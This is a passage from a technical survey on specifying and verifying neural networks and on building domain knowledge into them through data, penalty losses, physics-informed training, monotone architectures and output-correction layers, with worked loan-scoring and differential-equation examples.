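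An output-range requirement limits the output for a given range of inputs. Collins has several for its part-lifetime networks. The oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and outputs one of five pieces of advice. One specification requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The engineers who designed the system wrote this specification, which depends on knowing what the network's inputs and outputs mean.

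Some requirements come from physics. In one benchmark, networks predict how to run a power grid for a given demand. The power entering and leaving each junction must balance, and power lines, generators and voltages must stay within their limits. A network can't be expected to meet these requirements exactly, so the specifications cap the worst violation. They also vary the demand in ways that do not exactly match physical laws, so a counterexample may describe a situation that no grid operator would encounter.

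For a controller, the requirement covers a sequence of decisions. Proving directly that a drone always settles into a steady position would require following its flight indefinitely. Engineers instead look for a Lyapunov function, a number calculated from the drone's position and motion that falls at every step until the drone is steady. They then only need to prove that the number falls over one step from every state in a region. The benchmark for this uses a small neural network in place of the drone's equations of motion, so the proof applies to a real drone only if that network is accurate. Another benchmark requires a proof that every state marked as safe is safe, and that the controller never leads from a marked state to an unmarked one.

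### Monotonicity in the loan network

The first section mentioned the rule "missing more payments should never lower the risk score". Formally, if two applicants have the same x2 and the second has a larger x1, the second applicant's score must be at least as high as the first's.

The loan network breaks this rule if x1 and x2 can each be anything from 0 to 1. At (0, 0) both units output 0, so the score is 0. At (0.4, 0) the first unit receives −0.1 and outputs 0, while the second receives 0.4 and outputs 0.4. Missing 40% of payments therefore lowers the score from 0 to −0.4.

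No real applicant can be at (0.4, 0). If P includes x1 ≤ x2 for both applicants, the second unit stays off and the score is ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5), which can't fall when x1 rises. Adding this fact about payments to P therefore makes the rule true for every possible applicant, without changing the network.

The formula may not cover everything the lender intended. Keeping x2 fixed while x1 rises means that late payments turn into missed ones. An applicant might instead miss payments that would have been on time, which raises both x1 and x2. That can't lower a possible applicant's score either, but it is a separate requirement and needs its own proof.

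P can still include inputs that never occur. If every applicant has made ten payments, both shares are multiples of 0.1, so no applicant can have the values (0.38, 0.38). The lender's 38% claim would then be true, since the largest possible x2 below the limit would be 0.3. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the same problem with yes-or-no inputs, which specifications often allow to take any value from 0 to 1. Listing the permitted values separately would be more accurate, but each extra case greatly increases the computation needed for verification.

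### Writing specifications in VNN-LIB

Most verifiers read specifications in a language called VNN-LIB and read the network from a separate file. A VNN-LIB specification lists the conditions a counterexample must meet. For the 38% claim, these would be the conditions in P together with y ≥ 0.25, the opposite of Q. If the verifier returns "unsatisfiable", no counterexample exists and the claim is proved.

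VNN-LIB 1.0 had no precise grammar, so verifiers accepted slightly different versions of the language. It could describe only one network with one input and one output. To compare two runs of the same network, people had to merge two copies into a larger network. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the verifier then checks a different file from the one in use, and can't reuse results from one copy for the other.

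In version 2.0, a specification can name several networks and state that two of them are the same. Apart from a line giving the version, the loan rule looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [2])
  (declare-output B real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C real [2])
  (declare-output D real [1]))

(assert (>= A[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= C[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= A[1] 0.0))
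(assert (<= A[1] 1.0))
(assert (>= C[0] A[0]))
(assert (== C[1] A[1]))
(assert (<  D[0] B[0]))
```

A and C are two applicants, and B and D are their scores. Numbering starts at zero, so A[0] is x1 and A[1] is x2. The last line describes the failure, in which the applicant who missed more payments gets the lower score. The specification is satisfiable, for example by A = (0, 0) and C = (0.4, 0). Adding the line `(assert (<= C[0] C[1]))` makes it unsatisfiable. The same constraint then holds for A, because A[0] is at most C[0] and A[1] equals C[1].

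Version 2.0 can also describe networks with several inputs or outputs, values inside a network, and pairs of networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after compression. It requires a type for every number. The type `real` in the example lets the verifier assume exact arithmetic, although computers round. Researchers have found inputs where rounding breaks a property that a verifier had proved for exact arithmetic, so a specification's author who chooses `real` now accepts that risk explicitly.

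The language still has no sine or cosine. Because version 1.0 lacked them, the power-grid benchmark included those calculations in the network itself, and it would need the same workaround now.

### Requirements with no formula over pixels

The condition x1 ≤ x2 was enough to describe the possible applicants. Nobody has a comparable formula for the pictures a car's camera could take, or for which of them show a pedestrian. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) raised this problem early on, with the question of how to specify a module that tells humans from other objects.

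Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of requiring a car to slow down when a stop sign appears. A formula for this requirement would have to describe the pixels of every possible stop sign, at every position and angle. Breaking the concept into parts doesn't help much. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that defining "pedestrian" by legs, torso, arms and head requires defining those as well.

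The objection is correct about the full requirement, so researchers have proved or checked something narrower, and other evidence has to cover the rest.

Developers can write a specification in terms of concepts that another model recognises. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) presents a language in which a developer can write that a picture classified as a truck shows wheels more strongly than ears. Xie and colleagues train a second network to detect stop signs, and their specification is "if the second network detects a stop sign, the first must slow the car". A verifier can check this, but it proves only that the two networks agree. If both miss a faded sign, the car drives past it without breaking the specification. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training the second network on different data, which makes shared mistakes less likely but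 doesn't rule them out.

Requirements can also concern a perception system's outputs alone. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her, but the software kept changing its classification of her, so it could not predict her path. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) presents a logic for writing requirements such as "the system classifies each object correctly in at least four of every five frames". Engineers can test these requirements on recorded drives, but passing does not prove that the system will meet them on other drives.

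Another approach is to describe how the images are produced. A street simulator's settings specify where the pedestrians are, so *CAMUS* (2019) proposes writing specifications over those settings instead of the pixels. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) trains a small network to generate the camera image from the vehicle's state and a few physical conditions, such as lighting. P is then a range of states and conditions, and the verifier analyses the image generator and the controller together.

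The verification procedure was tested on a car that has to brake for an obstacle, where settling a case means either proving safety or finding a crash. On an existing version with grey images and an older image generator, it settled every case, including the 38% that the best previous verifier had left open. On the colour version, for which nobody had reported results, it settled over 80% with the new generator. The guarantee applies to a real car only as far as the generated images match what its camera would see, and no proof covers that match.

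The remaining option is to verify a component whose inputs people can describe. The aircraft networks receive distances and angles instead of pictures, so their engineers could write specifications. VNN-COMP also includes a small filter for chatbots, which recognises, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The filter takes as input 30 numbers that a language model computes from the user's sentence. Its specifications require it to give the same answer everywhere in a box that contains the numbers for various rewordings of a question. The proof does not cover the language model, so the numbers for a new rewording could fall outside the box.

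Verifying a component helps only if the rest of the system uses it properly. Cordeiro and colleagues divide the argument into three proofs: that the network meets its specification, that converting real objects into numbers and back preserves this guarantee, and that the surrounding program works with any component that has the guarantee. When the clerical error swapped the lender's two columns, the conversion failed, but the network's own proof remained correct. *VERIFAI* (2019) starts with a requirement on the whole system, such as "the car never hits anyone", and examines the perception component only for its effect on that requirement. This avoids having to define a pedestrian in pixels, but the analysis needs a model of the road and everyone on it.

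### Where specifications enter a project

*Machine learning with requirements* proposes writing down requirements before collecting data and using them at every later step. Developers can first use them to improve the data. Some of the training labels for the driving videos break the known rules, such as by marking a vehicle as both approaching and moving away. Labelling software could prevent these errors by offering only the permitted combinations. Developers can then use the requirements to choose the model's structure, and to train it on unlabelled examples by teaching it to return outputs that obey the rules. During testing, they check each requirement, with a verifier where possible. If a requirement fails and they can't repair the model, they revise the requirement or have another part of the system handle the failure.

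According to the manifesto, developers should expect requirements to change during a project. When something unexpected happens, they should first ask whether the requirement was right, and then whether the data represent the problem properly. For the loan network, they would respond to the counterexample at (0.4, 0) by adding x1 ≤ x2 to the specification before considering retraining. They could then search the old loan records for entries that break this condition, since those must be errors. Once the network is in use, the lender's software can reject any application with x1 > x2, so that the proof covers every record the network scores.

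## Adding domain knowledge through data and training penalties

Developers can use domain knowledge, such as the lender's knowledge that x1 cannot exceed x2, to train a model as well as to complete a specification. *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) defines informed machine learning as learning from both data and prior knowledge. The prior knowledge must come from an independent source, have a formal representation and enter the learning process explicitly.

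Knowledge here means validated information about how things relate in a given context. The validation can come from scientific experiments or the shared experience of specialists. Designing a model's input features by hand also draws on knowledge, but usually falls outside this definition because nobody states that knowledge separately.

### Where knowledge comes from and where it enters

Von Rueden and colleagues classified a large number of methods with three questions: where the knowledge comes from, how people represent it, and where it enters the learning process. It may come from science, from everyday life or from experts. It can enter at four points:

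- the training data
- the hypothesis set, meaning the functions that the model's structure allows
- the learning algorithm, which includes the loss function
- the final hypothesis, meaning the trained model, whose outputs people can check against what they know

| Representation | Example | Usual entry point |
|---|---|---|
| Algebraic equation or inequality | Nothing travels faster than light | Learning algorithm |
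| Differential equation | Force equals mass times acceleration | Learning algorithm or hypothesis set |
| Simulation results | Pictures of simulated traffic | Training data |
| Spatial invariance | An equilateral triangle looks the same after a turn of 120° | Hypothesis set |
| Logic rule | If a traffic light is red, it is not green | Hypothesis set or learning algorithm |
| Knowledge graph | "Man" and "shirt", joined by the link "wears" | Hypothesis set |
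| Probabilistic relation | Two measurements are independent | Learning algorithm |
| Human feedback | A specialist corrects outputs with a mouse | Learning algorithm |

The last column shows what researchers have done most often, which is not always the best choice. Developers can also choose a method based on what the knowledge lets them compute. If they can use it to produce examples with correct answers, they can add those examples to the training data. If they can measure how much an output violates it, they can add that measure to the loss as a penalty. If no violation is acceptable, they need a hard constraint, built into the model's structure or into a correction of its output. In every case, they can check the trained model against the same knowledge.

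Beckh, Müller and colleagues argue in *Harnessing Prior Knowledge for Explainable Machine Learning* that added knowledge can make a system more interpretable because it is often a component that people can read. This is true of a knowledge graph that the model uses for each prediction, but less so of extra training examples and penalties, which only change the model's weights.

### Simulated and altered examples

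Data augmentation creates new examples by altering existing ones in ways that should not change the answer. For example, a mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Similarly, chemists can write one molecule as several strings of symbols. *Improving Deep Learning Models via Constraint-Based Domain Knowledge* (Borghesi, Baldo and Milano, 2020) describes a molecule classifier whose developers added these alternative strings to its training data.

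A simulation can produce examples that nobody has recorded, such as a city street in particular weather and lighting. Nobody has to label them by hand, because the program placed every pedestrian. But any error in the simulation becomes an error in the training data, and the network may learn quirks of the simulated pictures. Developers can detect these problems by testing on real examples, where accuracy will be lower than on simulated ones.

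Altering an example but keeping its label introduces an error if the alteration changes the correct answer. For example, a handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. A lender would make a less obvious mistake by copying the record of every borrower who defaulted, raising the share of missed payments and labelling the copy a default too. The rule that missing more payments never lowers the risk doesn't justify these labels, because a high-risk borrower may still repay. The copies would therefore make applicants look riskier than they are.

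### Penalties for breaking an equation or inequality

A penalty avoids having to invent labels. The developer adds a term to the loss:

total loss = data loss + λ × knowledge loss

The knowledge loss measures how much the model's outputs break the rule, and λ sets its weight. For example, water in a lake cannot get less dense with depth. If a model predicts the density at two depths, the knowledge loss can be ReLU(density at the shallower point − density at the deeper point), which is zero when the rule holds. This calculation doesn't use measured densities, so developers can also apply it to unlabelled inputs.

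A penalty creates a soft constraint, because the trained model may still break the rule if doing so fits the data better. Suppose two past borrowers have the same x2. One missed 20% of payments and defaulted (label 1), while the other missed 40% and repaid (label 0). A flexible model could fit the data perfectly by giving them scores of 1 and 0, but this would break the lender's rule, since the borrower who missed more payments gets the lower score.

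With squared error as the data loss and the drop in score as the knowledge loss, the best scores are 1 − λ/2 and λ/2 for any λ up to 1. At λ = 0.5 they are 0.75 and 0.25, so the model still breaks the rule. At λ = 1 both scores are 0.5, and the model no longer breaks it. The right weight depends on the data and on the size of the other terms. Borghesi and colleagues warn that the weight is hard to choose and can strongly affect the result.

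Repetto (2021), in *Multicriteria interpretability driven Deep Learning*, used a similar penalty to train a network to predict which Polish manufacturers would go bankrupt within a year. The data covered 5,910 firms, of which 410 failed, and the model used six financial ratios. For each ratio, the penalty depended on the slope of the predicted risk, so an expert could state whether a higher ratio should raise or lower the risk. Where experts had no opinion, the penalty was zero. In validation, the ordinary network did poorly without the penalty, but with a penalty weight of 0.3 it ranked a failing firm as riskier than a surviving one more than 80% of the time. However, Repetto's formula has no ReLU, so it keeps rewarding a steeper slope after the direction is right.

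### Physics-informed training

A physics-informed neural network represents the solution of a differential equation, and its loss measures how badly the network breaks that equation. Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, give the standard form, which in simplified notation is

L = λ_F × mean(F²) + λ_B × mean(B²) + λ_I × mean(I²)

F is the residual of the equation, the amount left over after substituting the network's output into it. B and I are the errors in the boundary and initial conditions. Each mean is over a finite set of chosen inputs, called collocation points.

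Suppose a quantity u shrinks at a rate equal to its own size, so u′(t) = −u(t), and starts at u(0) = 1. The exact solution is e^(−t), which is about 0.368 at t = 1. To keep the arithmetic short, we can replace the network with the straight line u(t) = 1 + at, which satisfies u(0) = 1 for any a. Its residual is u′ + u = a + 1 + at, which equals 1 + a at the collocation point t = 0 and 1 + 2a at the collocation point t = 1. The loss is the mean of the squares of these two values. It is smallest at a = −0.6, where it equals 0.1 and the line gives u(1) = 0.4. This is close to the exact value of 0.368, although the fit used no measurements of u after t = 0.

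### Penalties for breaking a logical rule

A logical rule is either true or false, so it has no slope for gradient descent to follow. The semantic loss solves this by using probabilities. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, treat each network output as the probability that one statement is true, independently of the others. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the statements obey the rule.

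Take a network that gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 to the statements A, B and C, and the rule "exactly one is true". Three combinations obey the rule:

| True statement | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 | 0.504 |
| B | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 | 0.054 |
| C | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1 | 0.014 |

They add up to 0.572, so the loss is −ln 0.572, or about 0.559. Raising the probability of A lowers the loss, and raising the probability of B or C increases it. Gradient descent therefore moves the network towards a probability of 1 for A and 0 for B and C. This happens even if B is the right answer, because the rule contains no information about which statement is true.

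With n statements there are 2ⁿ combinations. The rule "exactly one" is easy because only n combinations satisfy it, but the 41 labels of the ROAD-R driving videos have more than two trillion combinations. Adding up the probabilities of the combinations that satisfy the rules is a weighted version of the counting query, which is #P-hard in general. Xu and colleagues reduce the work by compiling the rules into a circuit in which AND becomes multiplication and OR becomes addition. The circuit gives the correct probability if the parts of each AND share no statements and no two parts of an OR can be true together. Computing the loss then takes time proportional to the circuit's size, but for some rule sets the compilation is intractable.

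Fuzzy logic is usually cheaper. It gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and replaces AND and OR with simple arithmetic, while NOT a becomes 1 − a. The drawback is that two equivalent wordings of a rule can produce different penalties. Here are the degrees of truth for the same network and rule in three standard fuzzy logics:

| Logic | a AND b | a OR b | "At least one, and no two together" | "Only A, or only B, or only C" |
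|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | ab | a + b − ab | 0.593 | 0.537 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, a + b) | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Gödel | smaller of a, b | larger of a, b | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The semantic loss uses 0.572 for either wording. Gödel logic also gives both wordings the same value, 0.7, but that value depends only on B, so small changes to A or C don't affect it and training gets no signal about them. In Łukasiewicz logic, if the three numbers add up to 1, as the outputs of most classifiers do, the "at least one" wording always has a degree of truth of 1, however undecided the network is. When Xu and colleagues tried two fuzzy versions of the rule on pictures of handwritten digits, one always gave exactly 1 and the other stayed within 0.01 of it, so the network could learn nothing from either.

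*The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) reports that the product version generally performs best among fuzzy logics. It also finds that lost signals matter less when the rule is only a penalty, because the network still learns from the labels.

Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics (DL2) suits rules that compare numbers. It turns "a is at most b" into a penalty such as ReLU(a − b), so it can express the lender's rule directly. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) contrasts DL2 with fuzzy logics, whose algebra researchers understand better.

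### How much added knowledge helps

The benefit is largest when labels are scarce. Xu and colleagues trained image classifiers on a few labelled pictures and many unlabelled ones, using the semantic loss to teach the rule that each picture belongs to exactly one class. They then repeated the comparison with all the labels.

| Pictures | Few labels | Accuracy without → with the rule | All labels, without → with the rule |
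|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 78.46% → 98.38% | 99.34% → 99.36% |
| Clothing | 100 | 69.45% → 86.74% | 89.87% → 89.81% |
| Colour photographs | 4,000 | 77.13% → 81.79% | 90.96% → 90.92% |

On the digits, training with the rule on 100 labels gave higher accuracy than the 94.26% reached without it on 1,000 labels. A simpler penalty that only discourages undecided answers reached 96.27% with 100 labels, so most of the gain did not require logic.

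*A Quantitative Perspective on Values of Domain Knowledge for Machine Learning* (Yang and Ren, 2020) also used 100 labelled digits. The same rule raised accuracy from 83.72% to 87.25%, a much smaller gain, so the benefit depends heavily on the training set-up. Telling the network whether each unlabelled digit was at most 6 raised accuracy to 96.54%. Adding the "exactly one" rule and whether each digit was at most 3 raised it to 97.75%. These facts are partial labels, though, and somebody would have to supply them for every picture.

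Rules can help more when the outputs have to be consistent with one another. In another of Xu and colleagues' experiments, a network had to find the shortest path across a small grid by predicting which edges belonged to it. The semantic loss raised the share of outputs that formed a valid path from 6.99% to 69.89%, and the share of completely correct paths from 5.62% to 28.51%. Accuracy on single edges fell from 85.91% to 83.14%, so choosing between the models by that measure alone would have favored the one that found fewer correct paths.

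Engineering studies report similar results. In *Injective Domain Knowledge in Neural Networks for Transprecision Computing*, Borghesi, Baldo and colleagues (2020) used at most 5,000 examples per program to predict how much error the program makes when it stores numbers with fewer digits. Adding knowledge of how the program's variables depend on one another improved accuracy by about 38% on average, although one of the three methods they tested changes the network's architecture. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that a fuzzy-logic penalty designed to save memory improved leading models on ROAD-R at several amounts of labelled data.

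In physics, an equation can replace labelled data. In 2026 Andersen and Matsubara trained a network to solve an equation for a moving wave using 800 collocation points and no measured solutions. Its average relative error was about 0.0005%. The best earlier method in their comparison used 10,403 points and had an error of 0.59%. They improved on it by fixing a common failure of physics-informed training.

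### Low losses and wrong solutions

The equation for the moving wave is ∂u/∂t + 50 ∂u/∂x = 0, with u = sin(x) at the start. The exact solution is the same wave moving at speed 50. An ordinary physics-informed network instead learns a solution close to zero almost everywhere. Zero satisfies the equation, and only the starting condition rules it out.

Andersen and Matsubara found that the loss was low at the collocation points and high between them, which is overfitting. Earlier researchers had suggested instead that training gets stuck at a poor solution with a high loss, or that the computer's arithmetic is too imprecise. The straight line from the earlier example can also overfit. With a single collocation point at t = 1, the slope a = −0.5 makes the loss zero, but u(1) is then 0.5 instead of 0.368.

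To test the explanation about precision, they trained a network on another wave equation with more precise arithmetic. Training failed with 144 points, although other researchers had succeeded with 10,201. It succeeded on the same 144 points once they added a penalty on how steeply the residual changes around each point. Precision does matter for some equations. On one with sharp boundaries between regions, the loss stalled both at the collocation points and elsewhere, and more precise arithmetic fixed the problem. Developers can tell the two problems apart by measuring the loss at many random points not used in training.

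A badly weighted penalty can produce a low residual even at new points. *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks* (Musah, 2026) studied equations with two unknowns, where one must be the slope of the other. One version of each network predicted one unknown and calculated the other as its slope, so the relation always held. The other version predicted both separately, with a penalty of weight 0.001 for any mismatch. In 53 of 64 matched pairs, the version with the penalty had the lower equation residual but failed the constraint checks that the other version passed, so choosing by residual alone would have picked the wrong network. Musah recommends checking the constraints first and comparing residuals only among networks that pass.

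### Wrong or incomplete knowledge

If the equation is wrong, the loss may still look normal, because it measures agreement with the wrong equation. Suppose someone types u′ = −0.5u instead of u′ = −u in the earlier example. With the same two collocation points, the best line has a slope of about −0.385 and gives u(1) = 0.615, far from the true 0.368. Its loss is 0.0096, about a tenth of the loss with the right equation.

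*Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks* (McShannon and Dietrich, 2026) reports the same effect in a simulated box of fluid with a sliding lid. Errors of 5% to 100% in one coefficient changed the predicted flow by 26% to 71%, while the loss stayed between 0.0071 and 0.0089, compared with 0.0088 for the correct coefficient. Comparing two trained networks may not reveal such an error. On Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, networks with a coefficient 50% too high differed less from correct networks than the correct networks differed from each other. This was no longer true once longer training reduced the random variation.

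The remedy is to keep the trained network fixed and calculate which coefficient best fits its output. For the line trained on the wrong equation, this gives 0.45, close to the mistyped 0.5. The estimate is accurate only if the model nearly solves its own equation. A straight line can't do that, so even the line trained on the right equation gives 0.72 instead of 1. Real networks do better. On Burgers' equation, the check flagged every network whose coefficient was wrong by 2% or more, and wrongly flagged only 3 of 300 correct ones. On a different equation, where the wrong value also affected the network's structure, it missed errors of up to 2%.

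Wrong facts about individual examples tend to reduce accuracy gradually. When Yang and Ren reversed the "at most 6" information for 10% of the unlabelled digits, accuracy with that as the only added knowledge fell from 96.54% to 94.25%, still well above the 83.72% without added knowledge. Developers can look for such errors by removing one piece of knowledge at a time and measuring accuracy on trusted labels.

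A conflict between a rule and the data is another warning. In the two-borrower example, raising λ from 0 to 1 removes the violation but increases the data loss from 0 to 0.5. The lender should find out whether a record is wrong, the rule has exceptions, or one borrower was lucky.

When domain knowledge is incomplete, a network can satisfy it with a useless solution. For example, a digit classifier that always answers "3" obeys the rule "exactly one is true". Signs of this problem are a knowledge loss near zero together with poor accuracy, or the same answer for nearly every input. A network can also give correct labels and obey the rules while assigning the wrong meanings to its concepts, and measuring accuracy does not detect this.

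### Violations on new inputs

Even with correct knowledge and a sensible weight, a penalty covers only the inputs on which training computes it. About 30% of the grid network's outputs on test examples were still not valid paths. A low average violation can also hide a serious failure. A model that breaks a rule by 1 on one input in 10,000 and obeys it on the rest has an average violation of 0.0001.

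Developers should therefore count violations on new inputs, record the largest one, and search deliberately for counterexamples, although only a verifier can prove that none remain. They can also search during training. Borghesi, Baldo and Milano describe how DL2 lets developers query a network about inputs outside the training data and train it on them.

In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow and Capucci (2026) designed a logic for penalties with this problem in mind. They tested the trained networks by searching for counterexamples and by running standard verifiers. For networks trained with their logic, success against the search corresponded well to what the verifiers could prove, and more closely than for networks trained with the leading alternatives.

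## Building domain knowledge in so that the model cannot break it

A penalty makes violations less common but doesn't rule them out. *Logic and Neural Networks* (Belle, Benedikt and colleagues), the report of a February 2025 computer-science seminar at Dagstuhl, Germany, calls this an important open problem. One example is a robot arm that must not exceed a certain speed.

Suppose the limit on the arm's speed v is 1 and faster work is worth more, so the loss is −v + λ × ReLU(v − 1)². The best speed is then 1 + 1/(2λ), which is 1.1 for λ = 5 and 1.01 for λ = 50. A larger weight reduces the excess, but no finite weight removes it. Without the square, the best speed is exactly the limit if λ is above 1, but if λ is below 1 the loss keeps falling as the arm speeds up. *Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) warns that some problems have no solution once a penalty replaces the constraint.

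Developers can instead build a hard constraint into the network's weights, structure or final layer, so that the constraint holds no matter what parameter values training produces.

### Monotone networks

The loan network breaks the rule "missing more payments should never lower the risk score" on inputs where x1 exceeds x2, because its second unit subtracts x1 − x2. Reversing that difference repairs the network:

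y′ = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5) − ReLU(x2 − x1)

We can check the repair by multiplying the weights along each path from x1 to the output. The product is 1 × 1 = 1 through the first unit and −1 × −1 = 1 through the second. ReLU has a slope of 0 or 1, so a small rise in x1 changes the score by 0, 1 or 2 times that rise. The score therefore never falls as x1 rises, even on impossible inputs.

| x1 | x2 | Old score | New score |
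|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8, refuse | 0.3, refuse |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0, accept | −0.1, accept |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.3, refuse | −0.5, accept |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.3, accept | 0.5, refuse |

The repair also changes decisions about real applicants. For them, x2 − x1 is the share of payments made late, and the new network subtracts this share. It refuses exactly those applicants who missed at least 37.5% of payments, however many others they paid late. Some late payments lower the score, from 0 at (0.1, 0.1) to −0.1 at (0.1, 0.2). The paths from x2 have products of 1 and −1, so the score can fall as x2 rises. A lender who objects to this has to state a second rule, about x2, and retrain the network with both rules built in.

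In larger networks, developers usually fix the sign of each weight instead of checking every path. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises a method in which the developer marks whether each input may only raise the output, only lower it, or do either. The mark determines which signs the weights on that input can have, and later layers use non-negative weights. This adds no parameters and does not change the training procedure.

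With ReLU, however, non-negative weights produce only convex functions, whose slope never decreases as an input rises. A risk score that climbs steeply with the first few missed payments and then levels off is monotone but not convex. Activation functions that level off at both ends avoid this problem, but their flat ends give gradient descent little to work with. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, proved that four layers can approximate any monotone function if the activations alternate between ReLU and its mirror image, −ReLU(−x). Non-positive weights with ordinary ReLU and an even number of layers have the same effect, because two negative weights multiply to a positive one. But such a network can start with all its units off and receive no gradient, so they designed a layer that accepts weights of either sign:

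output = W⁺ × ReLU(x) + W⁻ × ReLU(−x) + b

Here W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. When x rises, ReLU(−x) falls or stays the same, so its product with a negative weight rises or stays the same.

On a set of loan records with 28 inputs, five of them monotone, this design predicted defaults with 65.4% accuracy. A rival method, which trains with a penalty and then uses a solver to check that the network is monotone, reached 65.2%. On the COMPAS data about rearrests, this design reached 69.5% and the rival 68.8%. Both methods produce a monotone network, but the solver's check can require a prohibitive amount of computation, whereas Sartor and colleagues noticed no extra running time with their design.

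Built-in monotonicity also shortens later proofs. If a score can only rise with both inputs, its maximum over all applicants with x1 and x2 up to 0.37 is the score at (0.37, 0.37), so one calculation is enough to check whether any of them can exceed a given limit. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, apply this idea to systems that change over time, such as road traffic. They train a monotone network to separate the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones, then need only a finite number of checks. They certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables. On their large benchmarks, earlier methods ran out of memory or didn't converge. The proof assumes the system itself is monotone, which someone has to know from its physics or structure.

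### Networks with built-in symmetry

Sometimes we know that certain changes to the input should not change the output. Suppose the lender keeps one record for each past loan, in no particular order. A network that applies the same function g to every record and adds up the results gives the same score whatever the order, because g(a) + g(b) = g(b) + g(a). This is true for any g the network learns, so training cannot break it.

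Convolutional layers, which are common in image recognition, treat position in a similar way by sliding one small set of weights along the input. With the weights (1, 2), the input (0, 1, 0, 0) gives the outputs (2, 1, 0), and the shifted input (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0, 2, 1). The outputs shift with the input, and their maximum stays at 2. An ordinary layer with the same input and output sizes would have 12 weights to learn instead of two. The maximum is not guaranteed to stay the same at the edge, though, since the input (1, 0, 0, 0) gives (1, 0, 0), with a maximum of 1.

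Symmetry can also help a network learn rules. SATNet, a network layer, can learn the rules of Sudoku from puzzles and their solutions. Swapping all the 3s and 7s in a correct solution gives another correct solution. Belle and colleagues include a talk by Hongseok Yang on SymSATNet, which turns such symmetries into a condition on the layer's parameters. This leaves far fewer parameters to learn, and SymSATNet did substantially better than SATNet on Sudoku and Rubik's cube. The condition guarantees that the learned rules are symmetric, but they could still be wrong.

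Developers can make an existing model symmetric by running it on every transformed version of the input and averaging the results. That takes four runs for quarter-turns of a picture but more than 3.6 million for the possible orders of ten loan records, so sharing weights usually takes less computation. Neither method works for a rule like "a traffic light cannot be both red and green", which doesn't involve transforming the input.

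### Correcting the output

Developers can enforce rules about outputs by adding a final layer that replaces a forbidden output with a permitted one. For example, a patient's predicted risk of diabetes within one year, p1, must not be higher than the predicted risk within five years, p5. If the network produces p1 = 0.3 and p5 = 0.2, the layer can replace them with the nearest permitted pair, (0.25, 0.25).

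For one linear rule of the form a · y ≤ b, where y is the list of outputs, the corrected output is

y − (a / ‖a‖²) × ReLU(a · y − b)

In the example, a = (1, −1) and b = 0. The excess a · y is 0.1 and ‖a‖² is 2, so the layer subtracts 0.05 from p1 and adds 0.05 to p5. If the output already obeys the rule, the ReLU is zero and the layer leaves it unchanged. Both a and b can depend on the input.

*HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) extends this formula to several rules at once. Its layer moves the output exactly to the limit of each broken rule without changing how far it is from the limits of the others. The paper also proves that the layer doesn't reduce what networks can represent, provided the function to be learned obeys the rules. The main restriction is that the rules must be independent of one another, so there can be no more rules than outputs, although each rule can set both an upper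 and a lower limit. For example, a model that predicts ten yearly risks can use nine rules to keep them in order and a tenth to keep the first one above zero, but it can't add an eleventh to keep the last one below 1.

Πnet, a method by Grontas and colleagues, avoids this restriction and works for any convex set of permitted outputs, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. It splits the rules into two groups that are easy to satisfy separately, such as equations and simple limits, and alternates between them until the result settles. After a finite number of rounds, the equations hold up to rounding, but the limits may hold only approximately. The researchers keep the layer in place during training because adding it afterwards can give worse results.

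Many rules are not convex. For example, a vehicle may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the average of the two routes goes straight through it. *DiffSlack* (2026) describes general nonlinear constraints as a harder problem. *HardNet++* (2026) proves that, under assumptions about the smoothness of the constraints, the violation shrinks exponentially with the number of correction steps. A system that stops after 20 steps may therefore still break a rule slightly.

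### Correcting labels with logical rules

Logical rules need a different correction, because a label is either present or absent. *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021) presents a layer that adds whatever labels the rules require. For the rule "every cat is an animal", such a layer can raise the score for "animal" to at least the score for "cat".

Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026), in *CASPER*, handle more general rules by fixing one variable at a time. Suppose a network gives an object in a street scene these probabilities, and the rule is that traffic lights do not move:

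| Variable | Probabilities |
|---|---|
| Object | traffic light 0.6, car 0.3, pedestrian 0.1 |
| Motion | moving 0.55, still 0.45 |

The layer first fixes the object as a traffic light, which leaves "still" as the only permitted motion. It then averages the probability of "still" with those of any higher-scoring motions and adds a small margin so that "still" scores highest. With a margin of 0.01, "still" gets 0.505 and "moving" gets 0.495.

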